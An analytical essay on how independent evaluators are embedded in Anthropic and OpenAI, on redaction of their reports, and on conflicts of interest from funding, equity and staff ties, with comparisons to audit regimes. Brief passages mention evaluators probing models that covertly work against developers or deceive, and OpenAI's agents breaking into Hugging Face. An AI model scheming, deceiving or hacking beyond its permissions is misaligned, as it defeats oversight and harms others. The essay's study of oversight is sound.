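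Amodei made the dispute easier to settle by promising in the December post that Anthropic would support all five elements and a federal law that worked mainly as a minimum. He said that this would soon be clear. The new Congress will amend any bill, and some amendments will burden Anthropic more than others. Legislators might choose evaluators for the companies, lower the harm thresholds, let regulators block a model before going to court, or replace the speed limit with a ceiling. If Anthropic accepts such changes when they protect the public at least as well, and its private lobbying matches its public statements, both charges will look much weaker. If it supports the 60-to-90-day wait but works to remove the provisions that the government could use against it, Mowshowitz will have been right about the draft and Sacks partly right about the motive.

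## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Embedded evaluators could give legislators what a frontier developer can't when it describes its own unreleased model: an account from someone who has seen the model and gains nothing from the answer. How much weight their reports deserve depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and who can end their access.

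### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to look for weaknesses in its newest models by attacking them, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but said in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that neither source existed yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

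METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August, but Anthropic did not announce their employee-like access until October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can make them remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

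OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

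Outside evaluators' terms differ even within one company. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, while Apollo Research usually wants to be paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo asks for a market-rate fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the AI company.

| | Who pays | Who chooses | What the evaluator may publish |
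|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic chose METR | Its own reports, minus what Anthropic redacts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture | Less than METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
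| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo's usual policy is to charge the company | OpenAI chose Apollo | Two reports, subject to redaction |

Both companies can end this access, because no American law yet requires them to grant it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months. OpenAI intends to do a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

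Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's pilots fall well short of that, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* plainly states. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

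Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This gives OpenAI a say over the most embarrassing kind of evidence. Apollo can, however, announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the restrictions on Apollo as essential. Transluce has a similar right. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

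### How much Anthropic redacted

METR's first long report from inside Anthropic shows how the redaction rule works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

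METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

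In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since details of how AI speeds up research would also help less careful developers. But they would help Anthropic's competitors too, so the company had both a commercial reason and a stated safety reason for secrecy, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have wanted. A finding that its research had doubled in speed might alarm regulators but please investors, who were about to get their first chance to buy the company's shares.

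The public still learns more from the report than from Anthropic's word alone. But readers who cannot see the evidence must trust METR's reading of it, so METR's independence matters more than it would if anyone could repeat the analysis.

### Reasons to trust METR

METR has criticised Anthropic's work in public. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

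METR disagreed on a more serious point in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

These reviews are evidence of METR's independence, because an organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would have left out the miscounted answer. They are weaker evidence of how METR would act under pressure, since both times it accepted that the risk was low. Its independence would face a harder test if it found that Anthropic should hold back a profitable model.

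METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months (METR's *Updates*), so it could survive a dispute with any single developer. It also works with several of Anthropic's competitors. If it became known as harsh, however, developers might all be reluctant to let it in, leaving it with little to evaluate.

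The disclosure terms have improved since the spring. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Anthropic can still remove non-public facts, but METR may now say that Anthropic has removed them and whether the conclusions depended on them.

### Friends, staffing and the revolving door

The writer SE Gyges considers all of this insufficient. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to do the same if that standard applied to its staff who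 deal with Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

Friendship can influence judgment as much as money does. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but readers can't tell from a general statement about "some staff" whether the people who wrote a particular report had friends at the company. Readers would need that information for each report, even without the names.

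Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could field enough evaluators for a game of poker, but this is an exaggeration, since METR's website now lists 25 technical staff. Still, two and a half people cannot continuously watch a company as large as Anthropic. They can investigate a few questions in depth, as METR did, but they may miss anything they did not think to ask about.

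Gyges's other financial complaint is that METR, which refuses cash from developers, accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges values these tokens in the millions of dollars. METR needs some of them because it can't test a model without running it. But it also uses them for its own research and engineering, and would have to buy them if a company stopped giving them away. METR could remove this financial interest by paying the normal price for everything except the tests.

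For Gyges, the most important point is that METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can replace it with another. The company doesn't have to threaten this, because evaluators already know it can.

Karpf agrees with Gyges about METR and adds an argument about pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he predicts that an evaluator with the same skills who works at the next desk for a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Unless evaluators earned similar salaries, he argues, they would become a source of recruits for the companies they inspect. In practice, the money for those salaries would come from people heavily invested in Anthropic.

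This prediction may not hold for people who joined a nonprofit because they care about its mission and who had already turned down better-paid work. But it matters even if it holds for only a few members of a small team, and METR's disclosures include an example.

Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI. An evaluator from this background might overstate a danger, while one who hopes to work at Anthropic might understate it. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because one person may have both, and the stronger one could vary from question to question.

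### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI.

After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry in a blog post, people involved in the project pointed him to its standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that AEF-1 is 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all of them about AI and about a third of them to its authors' own work. Medical journals' standard conflict-of-interest policy takes about a page. Comparing their lengths is slightly unfair, because AEF-1 also covers evaluators' access and working conditions. His complaint that AEF-1 ignores decades of experience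 in medicine is stronger, as its individual clauses show.

**Employment.** On the checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. The question does not cover a job that ended last month, past consulting or an offer of employment. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

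**Job offers.** One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. The assessment still listed "No" for the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was correct. Bak-Coleman's source is the assessment's own disclosures section, where METR reported the talks. The example therefore reflects worse on the checklist than on METR's honesty.

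Disclosure was a mild remedy, however. American law treats a federal official's job negotiations with an organisation much like owning shares in it. An adviser to the Food and Drug Administration who was discussing a job with a drug's manufacturer would have to stay out of the meeting on that drug or get a waiver. METR could likewise remove anyone who begins job talks with an AI company from work on that company, and it could ask the company not to recruit METR's evaluators until some time after their report.

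OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so at least one developer has gone beyond the checklist on conflicts of interest.

**Family and friends.** AEF-1 asks about shares held directly by a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman invents a case to show what this leaves out. An evaluator gives his shares in a company to his sister, who still runs it, and then starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal the sister's shares, the father's investment or the sort of friendships that Gyges describes.

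**Competitors' stakes.** The standard forbids the company under evaluation to have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It does not forbid control by a competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares a competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

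It is hard to tell which way Goodfire's interests would bias its findings. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Anthropic, which owns part of Goodfire, might prefer a harsh report on OpenAI, while the possibility of a sale to OpenAI gives Goodfire a reason to write a kind one. Any bias does limited harm as long as Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it would do more if legislators began to rely on Goodfire's published findings.

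**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Gyges raises the same concern about METR. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a foundation funded mainly by Anthropic investors, given through a RAND Corporation programme.

An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and a disclosure form can do little to prevent this. Everyone in the field shares that hope, so the evaluator may have nothing specific to disclose. Guaranteeing access for several years would help more than adding another question to the form.

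AEF-1 requires evaluators, in general terms, to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to their work. An honest evaluator would list a job offer or a sister's shares under that clause, and METR disclosed the job talks without a specific prompt. But the clause leaves evaluators to decide which of their own interests are relevant, and people are poor judges of that, which is partly why specific questions exist.

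### Bank examiners and Arthur Andersen

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, since both sit among the employees and see confidential records. But a national bank examiner has a legal right to inspect all of a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. The examiner's agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. National banks must pay the fees that fund the agency, but they cannot choose their examiners or send them away.

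Karpf thinks the banks tolerate this only because the government requires it. He finds a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001. Enron chose Andersen and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's building, and Enron hired many of its accountants from the firm. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, which hid large debts.

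The fee was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm did not need Enron's money, but the partners who ran the account depended on it for their careers. Similarly, Accenture earns around $70 billion a year and could easily survive without Anthropic, but its staff on the project may feel that they depend on Anthropic. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it separated in 2000 and had no part in the Enron audits.) Anthropic said in its October statement that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture, which has also built much of its programming around Claude, so Accenture does not obviously meet that standard.

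METR resembles Andersen less, because it takes no fee and has never claimed the authority of an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should call them audits. Gyges has a stronger case against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR for failing to live up to it.

Legal powers do not guarantee independence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much, and his 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks. METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings secret. Outsiders can read METR's public reports and notice if it has become too lenient, provided the company has left enough evidence in them.

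### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best test of who should choose and pay an inspector comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed several things at once over two years:

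1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so that the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, which did not depend on pleasing the factory.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

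Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers that would pass.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which makes it hard to blame the old results on incompetence or on a few dishonest firms. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varied between factories), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

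The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks if auditors had found it easier to invent readings than to take them. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that received the reports and could close a factory. An accurate report about an AI model would likewise change less if nobody had the power to act on it.

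The pollution-testing reforms are harder to copy in AI evaluation because results can depend more on how the data are analysed. An engineer who measures a chimney's emissions twice should get roughly the same answer. METR's main measure of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so two honest teams could disagree. Back-checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether a model completes a hacking task or whether a company miscounted its survey. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

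Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators without serious conflicts of interest. Gujarat had many audit firms to choose from, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and the same few already work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What practice and law now include

None of the 2026 arrangements assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is sensible, but a body that both sides trusted could do it just as well.

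Evaluators are paid from a common pool only in a loose sense. Donors fund METR's work at every company, so no developer can reward it with a larger fee. Accenture is paid by its client, which is the arrangement Gujarat abandoned. Anthropic has said it would prefer a pooled fund, and it could start one with other developers without a new law, as long as somebody else decided how to spend the money.

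The largest gap is that nobody with the same access as METR routinely checks its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The British government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could repeat a sample of METR's analysis without giving the evidence to Anthropic's competitors. The institute also funds METR, so it would have to disclose that or find another body to do the checking.

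The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and several AI companies signed in September, promises little more. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire their own outside auditors by the end of the month. The administration set a January deadline for minimum standards on the companies' internal controls. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitment under the Accord, which suggests that the commitment is flexible.

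Illinois has gone further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by ending a pilot. But requiring companies to have an auditor, as Gujarat's factories were under the old system, does not by itself stop them from choosing a friendly one and replacing it after a bad report. Anthropic's October draft bill would have displaced state laws like this one while letting evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the developer.

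American accounting law offers a compromise for legislators who think random assignment is too ambitious. After Enron, Congress left companies paying their auditors but changed much else. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002:

- independent directors hire the auditor, instead of the executives whose accounts it examines;
- auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client;
- a company generally cannot use an audit firm if one of its top finance executives worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year; and
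- a new oversight board inspects samples of the firms' audits, much like Gujarat's back-checks.

A state could write all four into its rules for AI evaluators before 2028. The first would change OpenAI's pilots least, since a committee of its foundation's board already hears disputes and could take over choosing the assessors. The third would need to be broader for AI, covering research jobs as well as senior finance posts, because evaluators are likely to be offered research jobs.

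## Foundations, staff and campaign money tied to AI wealth

Evaluators and campaign groups that refuse money from AI developers still need other funders. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from people who invested early in AI companies or work for them, so advocates can have a conflict of interest even if they have never owned shares in an AI company. AI investors also fund campaigns against regulation.

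### Investors who fund safety groups

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) describes how Tuna directs the couple's giving, which includes AI safety, with help from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Fortune (2025) also reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in early 2025.

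Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, alleges that it is Good Ventures and that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures had about $5.9 billion in assets at the end of 2023, before the transfer, so a stake of that size could well make up most of its holdings. But outsiders cannot check the allegation until the couple say where the shares went, which they could easily do.

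The transfer was only a partial divestment. The couple can no longer grow richer from Anthropic, but a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about. Moskovitz has nevertheless criticised the company, saying in a statement to the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." His criticism is better evidence of independence than silence would be, though Anthropic also says that everyone should slow down.

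A recent gift suggests another remedy, which is to commit AI wealth to unrelated causes. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of Coefficient's AI profits will buy mosquito nets, so that money cannot also pay for AI advocacy. However, Coefficient will still have an interest in the value of its investments until it sells the shares, because a fall would mean fewer nets.

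Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and is another major donor to AI safety. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone afraid of AI would invest in it, but gives three reasons:

- Prominent founders can raise money without him, so his refusal would not have stopped Anthropic.
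- He gives more when he is richer.
- His donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments should do well.

The last reason makes Tallinn's portfolio a sort of insurance policy. But it pays out when AI companies are most powerful, and the money comes from their success. Investing in a company can also look like endorsing it, and may make later criticism awkward. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to become biased in its favour. Tallinn has said he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had also declined to invest.

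### Giving by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give far more than Moskovitz and Tallinn. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged most of their equity to charity. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. When employees donate shares, the company donates additional shares of its own. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* found the cost of these company donations in figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

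*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection assumes that OpenAI also lists its shares. Much of the money will probably go to global health, animal welfare and other causes unconnected with AI. But AI safety is such a small field that even a small fraction of $40 billion would transform it.

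Anthropic's employees already know many of the people who would receive their donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the policy's February 2026 revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

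Some potential recipients are better prepared for this than others. METR has strict limits on such gifts, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on donations from developers' employees. A group without a policy will have to decide whether to accept a large gift after it has been offered.

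Anthropic is also setting aside 5 percent of its shares for its own fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company promises that none of this equity will pay for lobbying or political donations. The promise covers only the fund, so Anthropic can still make political donations from its ordinary income.

### Influence without instructions

Bass claims that safety groups cannot risk hurting Anthropic's share price because their funding depends on it. This is probably the weaker worry, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, of which $6 billion is in one developer's shares, and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year. A campaign group gets $2 million of its $5 million budget from the foundation.

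If the group publishes a damaging report and the shares fall by 1 percent, the foundation loses $60 million, or 0.6 percent of its assets. If the foundation then cuts every grant in proportion, the group loses $12,000. But if the report offends the foundation and it stops funding the group, the group loses $2 million. A sensible director would therefore worry far more about offending the foundation than about the share price.

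Donations from people who work at frontier developers may gradually move the AI safety field closer to the developers' views, even if no donor threatens anyone and every donor and researcher is sincere. These employees mostly believe that a careful company can build advanced AI safely, or they would work elsewhere. When they give to AI safety, they are likely to choose research, testing and moderate policy work that fits this belief, on the advice of friends and grantmakers who tend to share it. The groups they fund grow and hire young researchers, some of whom later move to a developer or a foundation and recommend their former colleagues. Groups that want the companies to stop altogether receive less and may shrink.

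Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient does not fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might simply think that public protest is a poor use of money, and a single refusal is consistent with either explanation. A better test would compare many groups over several years. The selection theory would gain support if groups that asked for binding limits on developers grew more slowly than equally competent groups that did not.

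A donor's stake in one AI company can create a conflict of interest when its grantee investigates a competitor. Coefficient supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A harsh report on OpenAI could have benefited Anthropic, in which Coefficient's biggest funders had invested. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings. Stan warns more generally that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations."

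### Grantees who criticise Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's critics receive money tied to the company, which suggests that such money does not necessarily buy loyalty. Shakeel Hashim, who attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026, edits Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient. Transformer disclosed this funding in an article about whether AI wealth would compromise safety groups. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

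These examples rule out the theory that funders forbid criticism. They are weaker evidence against the theory that funders select grantees who already share their views, because Hashim wanted Anthropic to support stronger rules, and a donor who believes in Anthropic's mission might want the same. A grantee that told the company to close down would be stronger evidence against selection.

The field has other sources of money. The British government funds safety research, including some of METR's, and the Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton foundations have begun to support work on AI. Coefficient has asked for more funders, admitting that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropy in the field and that others could correct its blind spots.

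Some foundations outside effective altruism have the same conflict. FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its administrators sold the stake for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how Mike Kubzansky, head of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, heard that the shares were for sale and immediately called Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation. Both organisations also fund work on technology's effects on society. Their grantees attract less suspicion than Coefficient's, mainly because fewer people know about the shares.

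### Joe Carlsmith's equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on whether advanced AI might seize power, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Like most of Anthropic's staff, he would receive part of his pay in shares. He said publicly that he would keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value, and acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

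A reader objected that this was not enough. The reader argued that someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe to train or release should make sure they would not lose a fortune by saying so, and that declining the shares would be one of the most basic precautions.

Carlsmith conceded most of this. He agreed that the conflict was real and involved more than unconscious bias, since an employee might see clearly that stopping was best for the world and still prefer not to lose the money. Refusing the shares would solve much of the problem, although a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But he was not willing to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also valued security, freedom to choose later jobs, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He provisionally decided to accept the equity and reconsider as he learned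 more about the role.

He deserves credit for admitting selfish reasons that most people in his position would leave out. But his plan to reconsider is weak because it leaves him to judge his own conflict of interest, and the temptation grows with the share price. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Ignoring dilution, each share roughly quadrupled in value over those nine months.

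Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the argument exaggerated the importance of money. He had pledged half of his equity to charity and could barely recall its value crossing his mind when he argued for something that would cost the company. He believed that friends, colleagues and even living in the San Francisco area had influenced him far more. A critic replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both could be right, but a company can change how it pays employees much more easily than it can change who their friends are.

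Carlsmith also raised a practical objection to asking safety staff to refuse shares. Equity makes up much of an AI researcher's pay, so safety staff would take a large pay cut while those making models more capable kept their shares. Some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. He considered paying safety staff the same total amount in cash instead. That would remove most of the conflict without penalising them, and Anthropic could afford to do it for the people whose judgments can delay a model. Recusal would not work, because someone hired to judge Claude's character cannot stay out of decisions about it.

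Owning company shares can occasionally make an employee's warnings more persuasive to colleagues, because he will share any loss he asks them to accept for the sake of safety.

### Fellows in government

Funders' ties to advocates first became a political issue over staff working inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics complained that the programme drew attention to speculative catastrophes and towards licensing, which could protect leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to Open Philanthropy. The organisers replied that Horizon took no policy positions and that the fellows worked for their host offices.

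The reply addresses the accusation of giving orders but not the worry about who gets selected. A programme that recruits people interested in AI risk does not need to tell them what to think, and a fellow who hopes for a think tank job afterwards may know who funds the think tank. However, congressional offices have few technical staff, and a senator who reads a fellow's memo can ask for a second opinion. Because the fellows were advisers, the main requirement was that everyone who dealt with them should know who paid them. The senator's office would know, but a lobbyist or citizen who met the same fellow might not.

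Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had a similar arrangement, helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If a respectable intermediary makes the companies' money harmless, it does the same for Open Philanthropy's.

The connection between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic has since changed. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up their personal stake, but Karnofsky has joined the company and the shares have become far more valuable. Anthropic now also funds its own fellows, although Fortune (2026) reports that it places them in nonprofits, not government. An office that accepts any privately funded fellow could deal with most of the problem by naming the funder on its website and keeping the fellow away from bills the funder is lobbying on.

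### Undisclosed ties among advocates of caution about regulation

Some people who want governments to wait also have undisclosed interests. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had between them co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which AI rules might affect. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, opposed SB 1047 and later helped lead the working group behind SB 53.

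In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own. It still did not name those authors or the companies, so a reader who wanted to take their interests into account would have had to look up all seventeen authors.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which goes too far, because anyone familiar with the field knew that Li had a start-up. Still, the article should have disclosed the ties, since it was for policymakers, who might not know. The omission doesn't refute the article's argument, and twelve of the authors had no such tie on the list.

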